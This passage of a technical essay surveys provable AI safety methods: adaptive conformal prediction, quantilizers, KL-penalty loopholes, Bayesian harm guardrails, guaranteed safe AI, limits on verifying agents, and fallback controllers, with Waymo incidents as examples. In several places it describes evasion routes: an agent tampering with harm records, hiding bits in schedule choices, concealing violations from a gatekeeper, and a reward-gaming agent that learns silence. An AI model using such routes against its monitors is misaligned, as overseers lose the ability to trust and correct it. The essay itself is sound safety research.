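Total variation can still exaggerate the danger. Suppose the errors used to be 2, 4, 6, ..., 200 seconds, all equally likely, and are now 1, 3, 5, ..., 199. The distance is 1, the largest possible, although the errors have shifted by only one second. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) instead uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares only the chances of staying below a threshold. In this example it is 0.01. The paper constructs a case in which the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound can establish 90% coverage but the total variation bound cannot at any setting.

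Either way, someone has to estimate the distribution shift. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* calls estimating the total variation distance impractical when the two densities are unknown, and derives bounds from unlabelled data instead.

### Correcting the interval as answers arrive

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, need no estimate of the shift. Let $\alpha$ be the target miss rate and $\alpha_t$ the rate that the interval at step $t$ aims for. After each answer arrives, the method sets

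$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.001.

Below 0, the interval covers every possible answer and cannot miss. Above 1, it is empty and must miss. So $\alpha_t$ always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, and the misses can't run ahead of the target or behind it for long. For any sequence of data whatsoever,

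$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\leq\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

With a starting value of 0.1, the right-hand side after 10,000 rounds is 0.91/100, or 0.0091. The miss rate is therefore between 9.1% and 10.9%, even if an adversary chooses the data.

This guarantee is unusually strong, but it covers only the average miss rate, which is an unusually weak property. A forecaster who answers "any time at all" on nine of every ten trips and gives an empty range on the tenth also misses exactly 10% of the time. Misses can also cluster. If 900 easy trips in a row produce no miss, $\alpha_t$ climbs from 0.1 to 1 and the intervals shrink to almost nothing. The next 112 trips can then all be misses before $\alpha_t$ drops below 0. For a robot that uses the intervals to keep clear of people, a run of misses like this matters more than the average.

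A step size of 0.1 would limit such a run to 12 misses, but the intervals would swing more between too wide and too narrow. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 when predicting the volatility of twelve stocks. The adaptive method kept coverage over two-year windows near 90%, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when the fixed method failed.

Later work improves short-run performance but adds assumptions. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds the error over shorter periods, but needs a smoothness condition to turn this into a bound on coverage. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) revises past errors, and keeps the long-run guarantee because it does not change the update rule. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) studies how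 much the coverage requirement increases prediction error.

The method already works on data from AI agents. *Green SARC* (2026), a system for controlling agents' costs, calibrated its cost predictions on short conversations and applied them to long ones. The fixed bound covered 98.8% of cases instead of 90%, so it rejected work needlessly. The adaptive version brought coverage back to 90.0%. The method suits costs because the true figure arrives soon after the prediction. If a harm is discovered only years later, $\alpha_t$ can't be adjusted for it in the meantime.

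### Staying within a multiple of a baseline

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent that chooses from a trusted baseline, such as the distribution of actions a person might take. This agent, called a $q$-quantilizer, ranks those actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a 0.1-quantilizer is guaranteed to have at most 10 times the expected cost of the baseline, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

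The proof takes one line. A quantilizer never picks an action more than $1/q$ times as often as the baseline does, so

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\leq\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

for every non-negative cost $c$, where $Q$ and $D$ are the two distributions. Nobody has to know what the cost is. If people cause some unforeseen disaster once in a million decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer causes it at most once in 100,000. A new hazard in the building raises the baseline's cost too, so the ratio of 10 still holds, though the absolute risk may not be acceptable.

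The ratio compounds when the agent quantilizes every step separately. Suppose a disaster takes six unusual moves in a row, each of which a person makes one time in ten. A person makes all six by chance once in a million tries. If each move also looks like the best one available, a 0.1-quantilizer makes all six for certain. Over $H$ steps the ratio can reach $(1/q)^H$, which is $10^6$ here. It stays at $1/q$ only if the total cost is the sum of each step's cost and no step affects the others.

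A designer can avoid the compounding by quantilizing whole plans, so that the factor of 10 applies once to the entire run, but the agent then improves much less on the baseline at each step. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for choosing whole policies in a finite MDP, under an assumption that generalises independent costs.

The restriction to non-negative costs also matters. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits the true reward into a part the designer wrote down and a hidden part that averages no worse than $-k$ under the baseline. Which strategy has the best guarantee depends on what other limits apply to the hidden part.

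| Hidden losses | Hidden gains | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Limited | Quantilize |
| Limited | Unlimited | Optimise fully, or imitate the baseline |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Imitate the baseline |

Unlimited gains cause trouble because they can offset unlimited losses in the baseline's average. Suppose half of the baseline's ordinary actions have a hidden gain of a million points and the other half have a hidden loss of a million. The baseline averages zero, but a 0.5-quantilizer that ranks the second half higher loses a million every time. *When to use quantilization* argues that a fully autonomous agent faces this problem, because ordinary actions can have enormous distant effects in either direction. The quantilizer's guarantee does not hold for such an agent.

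Carey's experiments are less encouraging than the theory. In three simulated tasks, quantilizers beat agents that optimised the stated reward. They clearly beat plain imitation in only one, with $q=0.01$, and did somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

### When the baseline is a learned imitator

Companies seldom have a person's true distribution of actions, so they train a model to imitate people. Suppose people would never delete a customer's database, but the imitator gives deletion a probability of 0.1% in a situation unlike its training data. A 0.01-quantilizer, which can make an action up to 100 times as likely, would never delete the database if it were based on people's true distribution, but could delete it 10% of the time if it were based on the imitator.

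Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, find the same weakness in the KL penalties that keep language models near a base model. They study an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable model of the people it watches. For any event that has never happened, each model of a person has a counterpart that behaves identically until the event and then pursues the reward regardless of the consequences. No amount of data from before the event can distinguish the two, so the imitator gives the second model less weight only because its description is longer.

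If the extra description takes 30 bits, the imitator keeps at least a billionth as much belief in the second model as in the first. An agent can wait for the event and then follow the second model for the rest of its life. The penalty for switching is a single payment of about 30 bits, however long the agent then acts. More training data uses up the simplest unprecedented events, but this raises the payment extraordinarily slowly. (Cohen and Hutter's pessimist relies on the same kind of model, but treats it as a warning.)

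The experiment used Mixtral, an open language model, as both the base model and a simulated student. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. It learned to say nothing, because silence led to empty replies, which scored a neutral 0.5. It used most of its KL budget on the first few silences, after which silence was the predictable continuation. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it chose the base model's over those of the agent with the larger budget 89% of the time.

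Longer conversations with the same total budget contained at least as large a share of silences. A developer who reports a small divergence per token may therefore be missing a complete change in behaviour, and should report the total. The experiment shows that a modest budget can allow a lasting switch to behaviour that people would hardly ever exhibit, but it doesn't test the theorem itself, because Mixtral is far from an ideal Bayesian imitator.

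Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to give each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. If one model gives "archive" a 60% chance and "delete" a 40% chance, and another gives the reverse, both actions get 40%. The remaining 20% is the probability of asking a person for help. If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, an agent that stays close to this cautious imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the person, and any action the person would never take gets a probability of zero. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator, and the agent needs someone to answer its questions.

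### The most pessimistic plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply similar caution to harm itself. Their guardrail starts with a set of theories about the world and updates their probabilities as data arrive. For each proposed action it does the following:

1. It ranks the theories from most to least probable.
2. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.
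3. It finds the highest chance of harm that any of these theories gives the action.
4. It blocks the action if that chance exceeds a limit $C$.

Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the chance of harm under them is 0.1%, 2% and 90%, respectively. With $\alpha=0.05$, the guardrail drops the third theory and estimates the risk at 2%. With $\alpha=0.005$, it keeps all three and estimates the risk at 90%.

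Let $w$ be the prior probability of the true theory. If $\alpha<\delta w$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the guardrail never underestimates the risk of any action at any step. The theorem does not require the data to come from a fixed process, so it covers changing rules and adapting players, provided that the true theory describes them. The guarantee does not apply if the set of theories excludes the true one.

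Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a game with ten actions, where too high a reward sets off an explosion. There were 1,024 possible reward rules, all equally likely at first. For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Above about 0.001, the theorem gives no confidence. With $\alpha$ near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action. At middling values, which are too high for the theorem to guarantee anything, it performed about as well as averaging the theories' estimates.

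Like a shield's risk limit, $C$ applies to each action separately, so the permitted risk adds up over an episode. With a limit of 10%, even a guardrail given the true theory allowed a high death rate over episodes of up to 25 actions.

Open-ended deployment makes $\alpha$ harder to choose. The initial probability has to be spread thinly across a set of theories broad enough to contain the true one. If the true theory starts with a probability of $2^{-100}$, 95% confidence requires $\alpha$ below $4\times10^{-32}$. Data will gradually rule out theories that predict badly, but not those that differ from the truth only about actions nobody has tried. The guardrail may therefore keep blocking harmless new actions. Bengio and colleagues say that limiting this overcaution is an open problem, and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe actions.

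They also consider an agent that might tamper with the record of harm. Under one theory, the data show whether harm occurred, and under another, they show only whether the system recorded it. The two theories make the same predictions while the record is accurate, so a small enough $\alpha$ keeps both under consideration. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. If an attempt succeeds anyway, the false records become evidence for the second theory, in which unrecorded harm doesn't count.

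## Deciding how far proofs can reach into the open world

A guardrail like the one Bengio and colleagues tested protects against harm only if one of its theories describes the world correctly. A broader proposal, guaranteed safe AI, would require such a description before any powerful AI system could act. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers should have to prove a level of safety in advance, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

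The proposal combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier's guarantee can be a proof that covers every input, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a bound as computing power grows. Dalrymple and colleagues add two demanding conditions. The specification should express how much risk a society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. If feasible, it should do this by over-approximation, allowing everything that can really happen and possibly more.

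### A battery on an island grid

Suppose a neural network controls a battery that keeps an island's electricity grid close to 50 hertz. Let $x$ be the deviation from 50 hertz. Once a second, the network chooses to supply $u$ megawatts, between −3 (charging) and 3. Demand exceeds generation by $d$ megawatts, which may be negative, and each megawatt of imbalance shifts the frequency by 0.1 hertz per second. The world model is

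$$x_{\text{next}}=x+0.1\,(u-d),\qquad |d|\leq 2.$$

The model allows $d$ to take any sequence of values up to the limit, so it covers both passing clouds and a saboteur who switches heaters on and off.

The specification requires $|x|$ to stay at or below 0.5 for two hours. To enforce it, a gatekeeper between the network and the battery accepts an action only if $|x+0.1u|\leq 0.3$. The imbalance can then add at most 0.2, so the next deviation is at most 0.5. An acceptable action always exists, because 2 megawatts in the right direction bring a deviation of 0.5 back to 0.3. By induction, the frequency stays within its limits.

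The proof doesn't account for the battery running empty. If the battery holds 10 megawatt-hours and starts half full, it can cover a constant shortfall of 2 megawatts for about two and a half hours, so the two-hour guarantee holds. But the operator has to verify the system again, with the battery's new charge, before the two hours end. If engineers can show only that $|d|$ exceeds 2 with a probability of at most one in ten million each second, the verifier can still report a failure probability of at most 0.072% over the 7,200 seconds.

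A real grid has many generators and controllers, so a simple interval is not enough. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann suggests using neural certificates where a closed-form proof is infeasible. One kind is a learned function whose value falls along every path the system can take, as the energy of a pendulum with friction does. Such a function is hard to find but much easier to check, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

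### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The British research agency ARIA is funding work on these tools through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*, and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Its original aim was to show that AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

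Both parts of that plan have changed. ARIA cancelled a phase that would have funded a team to develop specialised AI. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for training models went to open-source tools for modelling and proof instead. Ammann, who has since become director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

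ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* starts with cybersecurity and announces £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production software and hardware. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now communicate over the internet instead of dedicated wires. A DARPA programme is a good precedent, since its verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter.

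Ammann still lists energy grids and medical devices as later applications, and neither director says that modelling the physical world has failed. But a firewall is a much easier test than a grid, because its inputs are bits and its designers can describe every input it could receive. Success with a firewall would be weak evidence that the method works for physical systems.

### Can a model cover enough of the world?

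Critics of guaranteed safe AI object that the rules of physics, chemistry and biology aren't complete enough for a verifier to derive what a new machine or molecule will do. Advocates reply that the basic laws behind everyday matter are known, and that the model in a safety proof must be sound but needn't be complete. The island model is sound if the imbalance never exceeds 2 megawatts, even though it doesn't explain why people switch on their kettles.

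The critics answer that sound models are hard to get. Engineers' approximations hold only within a limited range, and most rest on measurements at the scale where engineers use them. Someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could hardly predict the forms of ice that appear under high pressure. To handle effects they can't model, engineers add generous safety margins, usually without proving that the margins are large enough.

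How much this matters depends on how wide the margin has to be. On the island, raising the limit on $d$ from 2 to 3 megawatts requires a stricter gatekeeper and shortens the guarantee to about 100 minutes. At 4 megawatts there is no guarantee, because a 3-megawatt battery cannot make up the difference and the frequency can drift by 0.1 hertz every second. For a system that talks to people, a sound model would have to allow almost any reaction to almost any sentence, so no useful chatbot could pass. Advocates concede this and recommend the method for domains with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, but not for chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do.

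### Harm outside the model

Suppose an AI writes a program that sends ordinary queries to database servers, and an old server somewhere has an undiscovered bug that this sequence of queries triggers. To prove that the program harms nothing elsewhere, a verifier would need the code of every system the program might reach and a definition of harm for each. The rule "affect nothing elsewhere" is easier to write down, but no useful program satisfies it. The proofs about the 239 fuzz-test programs avoided this problem because they covered only what an input could do to the program itself.

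Advocates reply by narrowing the task. A specification for one application only has to define the states that application must avoid, which is far easier than describing human values. For a machine that makes DNA, a biosafety board could list the permitted sequences, and engineers would prove that the machine makes nothing else. This design is sensible, but it leaves the hard biological judgement to the board. A more ambitious plan is to check whether any protein that a virus codes for could help it enter a human cell. That check would also block some useful gene therapies, and it would miss sequences that cause harm in other ways, such as by coding for a toxin.

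Advocates also want to limit what an AI can achieve through its answers. If the AI has to prove that its solution is correct and the only one, it can only give that solution or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit. But few practical problems have a single solution. If a million grid schedules are equally acceptable, the choice among them can carry about 20 bits. An AI that submits a schedule every half hour could send nearly 1,000 hidden bits a day, enough for a short message.

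Critics argue that the case for the importance of guaranteed safe AI doesn't match the case for its feasibility. Its advocates call it important because general AI systems may soon be too dangerous for people to deal with directly, but feasible because it works in closed, well-understood domains. The criticism is fair where advocates offer the method as a guarantee for a general agent. Many narrow guarantees could still be valuable together, since an AI that escaped its developers would have fewer ways to do damage if power grids, DNA machines and firewalls were all secure. But it could still attack unsecured targets or build its own equipment.

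### Matching the proof to the device

A proof is about symbols, so the proof for the island doesn't show that the battery's computer runs the verified code, that the frequency meter is accurate, or that nobody has rewired it. Ammann lists a version of this problem as open, because people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe that it concerns the system in front of them.

Advocates answer that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the real world, and that they at least write theirs down. They would also use tamper-resistant hardware, guarantees with short horizons, and monitors that switch to a backup controller when observations depart from the model. One critic replies that planning for monitors would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That goes too far, because the island's guarantee depends on $|d|\leq 2$, which a monitor can check.

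Timing is the more serious difficulty, as it was for self-repairing shields. If a generator fails and $d$ jumps to 5 megawatts, the deviation can reach −0.8 hertz within a second, before a monitor could bring in the backup controller.

### No checker for every agent

Nayebi proves that a general method for verifying agents is impossible even if the world model and the specification are both perfect.

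1. Assume that a program $V$ always finishes and correctly reports whether a given agent, in a given environment, has any chance of ever misbehaving.
2. Take any program $P$ and build an agent that runs $P$ internally, does nothing else, and commits a forbidden act if $P$ finishes.
3. This agent misbehaves if and only if $P$ finishes, so $V$ could tell us whether any program finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every $P$. Therefore $V$ does not exist.

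Nayebi concludes that overseers have three options: allow only certain kinds of agent, accept guarantees that hold with some probability, or rely on incentives, detection and response. He considers the first unlikely in practice and turns to the other two.

His next result limits the question to a fixed number of steps, such as the few thousand tokens of a typical safety test. It assumes that the verifier can simulate both the agent and its environment and can recognise misbehaviour. The number of steps may grow only polynomially with the size of their description. The verifier runs the simulation many times, adds random noise to each result to protect private data, and declares the agent safe if the average failure rate is below one quarter.

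This test doesn't establish what the proposition states. The proposition defines a safe agent as one with no chance of misbehaving within the horizon, but an agent that causes a catastrophe in one run out of five would almost always pass if the verifier ran enough simulations. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent could draw 100 random bits and misbehave only if they matched a stored password. No realistic number of runs would reveal that $2^{-100}$ risk.

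A fast, exact test for whether an agent's risk is zero is very unlikely to exist. An agent could guess an answer to a logic puzzle at random and misbehave if the guess is right. Its risk would be zero only if the puzzle had no solution, so the test would also solve a class of puzzles that computer scientists believe are intractable. Sampling can support only the weaker $3/N$ bound on the risk per run, provided the simulator matches the deployment.

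### Rulebooks for programs

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) studies a gatekeeper that reads AI-written programs and decides which may run. Each decision must rest on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The table shows whether such evidence exists for every program that breaks a rule, and for every program that keeps it.

| Rule | Evidence for every violation | Evidence for all compliance |
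|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let the output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Always answer every request eventually | No | No |
| Publish a signed statement before acting | No | Yes |

The pattern follows from what a finite record can prove. A record of a forbidden action proves a violation, but no record of good behaviour rules out a forbidden action at the next step. Under the last rule, a signed statement proves compliance, but its absence so far doesn't prove a violation, because the program might still publish one. Pérez-Acle therefore advises rule writers to require something the program visibly does, where possible.

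Every rulebook that never approves an unsafe program also fails to approve some safe ones. Consider a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety under the rulebook, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If the rulebook approved this program, it would be unsafe, so a sound rulebook can't approve it. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program is safe. The program needs to be only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's certificates.

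A time limit makes these questions decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation until the limit. No checker that is always right can be much faster in the worst case. A program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so a verdict that arrives well before the limit will be wrong. The finite memory of real computers doesn't help much either, because a machine with just 300 bits of memory has about $2\times10^{90}$ possible states.

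Ordinary programs seldom cause this problem. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. A test that watched the first eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs among the longest, which had 24 instructions, but a 128-step test missed none at any program length. However, an AI trying to get past the gatekeeper might design programs to hide their violations, unlike these random ones. The worst case is therefore the relevant one for an untrusted AI, while the simulations are more informative about honest mistakes.

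Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a different kind of limit. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan proves that every sound formal system has a threshold such that, for any $n$ above it, the system cannot prove that a particular case both complies with the policy and has complexity above $n$. If it could, a program shorter than $n$ could search for the first such proof and print the case, so the case's complexity would be below $n$.

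Hasan's theorem is valid, but it sets no limit on checking compliance alone, because the difficulty lies entirely in proving that a case is complex. The paper's further conclusion, that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity, therefore doesn't follow. Suppose a policy requires a text to begin with a 0. Half of all texts comply, many of them extremely complex, and a checker that reads the first character can certify every one. Similarly, a gatekeeper can check that a car's speed command is below 30 without analysing the millions of pixels that led to it.

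### Agents built to be provable

The valid theorems rule out a single checker that gives the right answer for every agent. They don't rule out a proof about one particular agent, especially if its designers built it with the proof in mind. The island's gatekeeper is a shield, so its guarantee holds even if the network runs a program that nobody can analyse. (The gatekeeper also needs a default action in case the network doesn't answer within the second.)

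Pérez-Acle makes the same point about rulebooks. A gatekeeper needs a checkable list that includes all the programs it must admit and none that it must refuse, even if the list doesn't classify every other program correctly. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, for example, admits only programs that it can prove safe. Such examples suggest that Nayebi is too quick to dismiss restrictions on what may run.

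In practice, undecidability mostly makes systems less useful, because a conservative verifier rejects some safe programs. Developers then have to rewrite those programs or supply better proofs, which AI models are making easier.

A wrong specification is more dangerous because the verifier accepts it. If the island's controller may also disconnect customers, it could keep the frequency within its limits by blacking out a town, and every step of the proof would be correct. In *The Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) distinguish verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). Better provers help mainly with verification, so Ammann's programme is also funding tools that look for hidden assumptions and surprising consequences in specifications.

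Those tools should work well for a grid, where engineers would quickly recognise a blackout as a failure and add a rule against it. For a general agent on the internet, nobody could finish the list of rules, so specification is the harder limit. Designers can still prove narrower claims, for example that the agent can contact only approved servers or spend no more than a fixed sum. Those proofs would not show that it uses the servers and the money harmlessly.

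## Keeping a guarantee in force after deployment

Suppose a proof shows that an agent can contact only a fixed list of approved servers. After deployment, people can change the list, the agent's software or the servers themselves, and nothing in the proof will alert anyone. Whoever is responsible for the system needs a procedure for noticing such changes and acting on them:

1. State the operating conditions in which the proof's assumptions should hold.
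2. Monitor each assumption, and record any that nobody can monitor.
3. Name a fallback, and show that it works from every state in which the system may need it.
4. Set an expiry, and list the changes that end approval sooner.
5. Name the people who can restrict or withdraw approval, and the evidence that would restore it.

### Operating conditions and their edges

Companies that build driverless cars state each driving system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it was designed for, such as the area, road type and weather. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies must also describe how a car reaches a "minimal risk condition", normally a stable stop, when it can't continue.

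At the edge of its ODD, a car can detect a hazard and still not stop for it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026. The car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads.

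On 18 November, several Waymo cars could not get through flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams. Waymo then paused its service there (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, it paused again, this time before the next storm arrived (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*). Pausing early is the better policy because a weather forecast gives hours of warning, while a car's sensors give seconds.

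### A monitor for each assumption

The delivery robot's long route, 4-1-2-3-6, needs a short list of monitors.

| Assumption | Monitor | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 is dry | Moisture sensor that the robot reads from cell 1 | Wait in cell 1 |
| Nobody moves the robot | Comparison of commanded and measured movement | Stop and call for help |
| The route has no new pit | Sensor that checks the floor one cell ahead | Stay in the present cell |
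| The software is the version in the proof | Comparison of the installed file with the approved one | Do not start |
| Nobody plans to push the robot twice | None | Limit who may enter the building |

One monitor can sometimes back up another. If the moisture sensor fails and the robot slides from cell 2 to cell 5, the movement monitor can still stop it there before it risks falling into the pit. Nothing backs up the floor sensor this way.

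People can report some changes that a system can't detect in time. Under California's new rules for autonomous vehicles, local officials can declare a temporary no-entry zone during an emergency. The company operating the cars then has two minutes to direct them to leave, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

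### Handing over control in time

Engineers often build the fallback as a simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, list its three parts:

- The advanced controller does the work. It may be a neural network that nobody can verify.
- The baseline controller, or fallback controller, is simple enough to verify.
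- The switching logic hands control to the fallback controller when the system is about to leave the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can still keep it safe.

Like a shield's guarantee, the result holds whatever the advanced controller does. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), at NASA, describe the architecture as an emerging way to use AI and other unverified software in safety-critical systems. The architecture's guarantee depends on verifying both the fallback and the switching logic, but Maderbacher and colleagues point out that many papers simply assume that the fallback is verified and the switching logic is correct.

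The switching logic must act while recovery is still possible. Suppose a car is driving at 18 metres per second, about 40 mph, and its sensors can recognise a flooded stretch from 60 metres away. The monitor checks the road every 0.5 seconds and takes 0.3 seconds to confirm a warning, and the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to respond. In the worst case, the car travels for a full second before it starts to slow. For speed $v$, delay $\tau$ and braking rate $b$, it needs

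$$v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

metres to stop. On a dry road, let the fallback brake at 5 metres per second squared, the rate above which California can require companies to report hard braking during tests.

| Conditions | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total | Stops within 60 m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, 1-second delay | 18 m | 32.4 m | 50.4 m | Yes |
| Dry road, 2-second delay | 36 m | 32.4 m | 68.4 m | No |
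| Wet road, 1-second delay, braking at 3 m/s² | 18 m | 54 m | 72 m | No |

In the last case, the car enters the water at about 8.5 metres per second, even though the monitor and the fallback worked as designed. It can stop in time on the wet road only if it is already driving at 16.2 metres per second or slower. If rain also cuts the sensors' range to 40 metres, the limit drops to 12.7 metres per second. The ODD should therefore include a lower speed limit for rain, which the car obeys before it detects any flooding.

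In this example, rain creates the hazard, weakens the brakes and shortens the warning. A designer who treats these effects as independent will badly underestimate the risk. Learned components have a similar problem, because two copies of a network, or two networks with similar training, may misread the same scene. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies this to perception, gives such shared faults as a reason to pair different algorithms or sensors instead of duplicating one.

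The system can also switch to the fallback too early. Verification tools overestimate where the system might go, and as these errors add up, the proven recoverable region shrinks and the fallback takes over more often than it needs to. Maderbacher and colleagues' design uses each takeover to try to enlarge the region. It tries to prove that the fallback would have been safe from the state the advanced controller was about to enter. If the proof succeeds, it adds that state to the region. If the proof fails, it searches for a short sequence of commands that would lead back to the region. The fallback keeps control in the meantime, so a slow proof affects performance but not safety.

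*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) drops the requirement to verify the fallback in advance and relies on checks at runtime. This allows more kinds of controller to be used, but the check must finish before the system has to act. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes designs that use a stored safe command sequence if the check doesn't finish in time.

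### When stopping is not safe

For many robots the fallback is to stop, but a stopped car can be a hazard. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped on San Francisco's roads because the traffic signals were out. People can also trigger a fallback on purpose. In 2023, activists immobilised driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. California now requires companies to report when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane, including whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on railway tracks.

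A monitor's false alarm is dangerous if the fallback doesn't work. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign. According to the California State Assembly's account, federal investigators found that a diagnostic function could mistake a harmless rounding discrepancy for an error in the car's location. The false alarm shut down the driving system, nothing took over in time, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds.

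Some systems have no safe state to wait in, so their fallback has to keep them running. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and the island's battery cannot disconnect without letting the frequency drift. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) also requires the fallback to return the system to the main controller's operating region by a deadline, without leaving the safe region on the way.

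Similarly, if a monitor stops a software agent halfway through moving customer records between two databases, some records may be missing from both. A better fallback is a transaction that either completes the move or undoes it. No fallback can undo a sent email, so the check has to happen before the agent sends it.

### Setting an expiry

The $H\eta$ bound gives a simple expiry rule. If the model's error is at most $\eta$ per step and the operator tolerates an added risk of $r$, the proof is good for

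$$H=\frac{r}{\eta}$$

steps. For an error of one in a million and an added risk of 1%, the operator must renew the proof within 10,000 steps. That is about a week for a system that acts once a minute, and 17 minutes for one that acts ten times a second.

To renew the proof, the operator has to confirm that the system is in a state from which the proof can start again, that the assumptions still hold, and that the evidence still supports the value of $\eta$. One period without errors is weak evidence for that value. By the $3/N$ rule, supporting a limit of one in a million takes about three million error-free steps, 300 times as many as the period contains.

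Renewing the guarantee also doesn't remove the risk from earlier periods. Each period can add another 1% risk, so the total over ten periods can reach almost 10%. If the 1% has to cover a service life of a million steps, the chance of error must stay below one in 100 million per step.

If the error may grow, the proof holds for fewer steps. For example, if the error starts at one in a million per step and wear could double it at a steady rate over 10,000 steps, the added risk could reach 1% after about 7,300 steps.

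Some changes should end an approval immediately, even if it has not expired. California's permits for testing autonomous vehicles last two years, but a company also needs a permit modification if it makes any of seven specified changes. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), these range from the level of automation to the days of operation, and each brings new mileage and safety-case requirements. For an AI agent, the equivalent list would include a new model, new tools, new permissions and a longer maximum running time.

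### Who can withdraw approval

On 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again, and the company's Safety Board decided on a recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the software prioritised avoiding other hazards, or failed to recognise the construction zone. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

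The fix did not prevent further incidents, including one in which three cars entered an active construction zone. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Before the cars can return, Waymo must show that they can detect and respond safely to such zones, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

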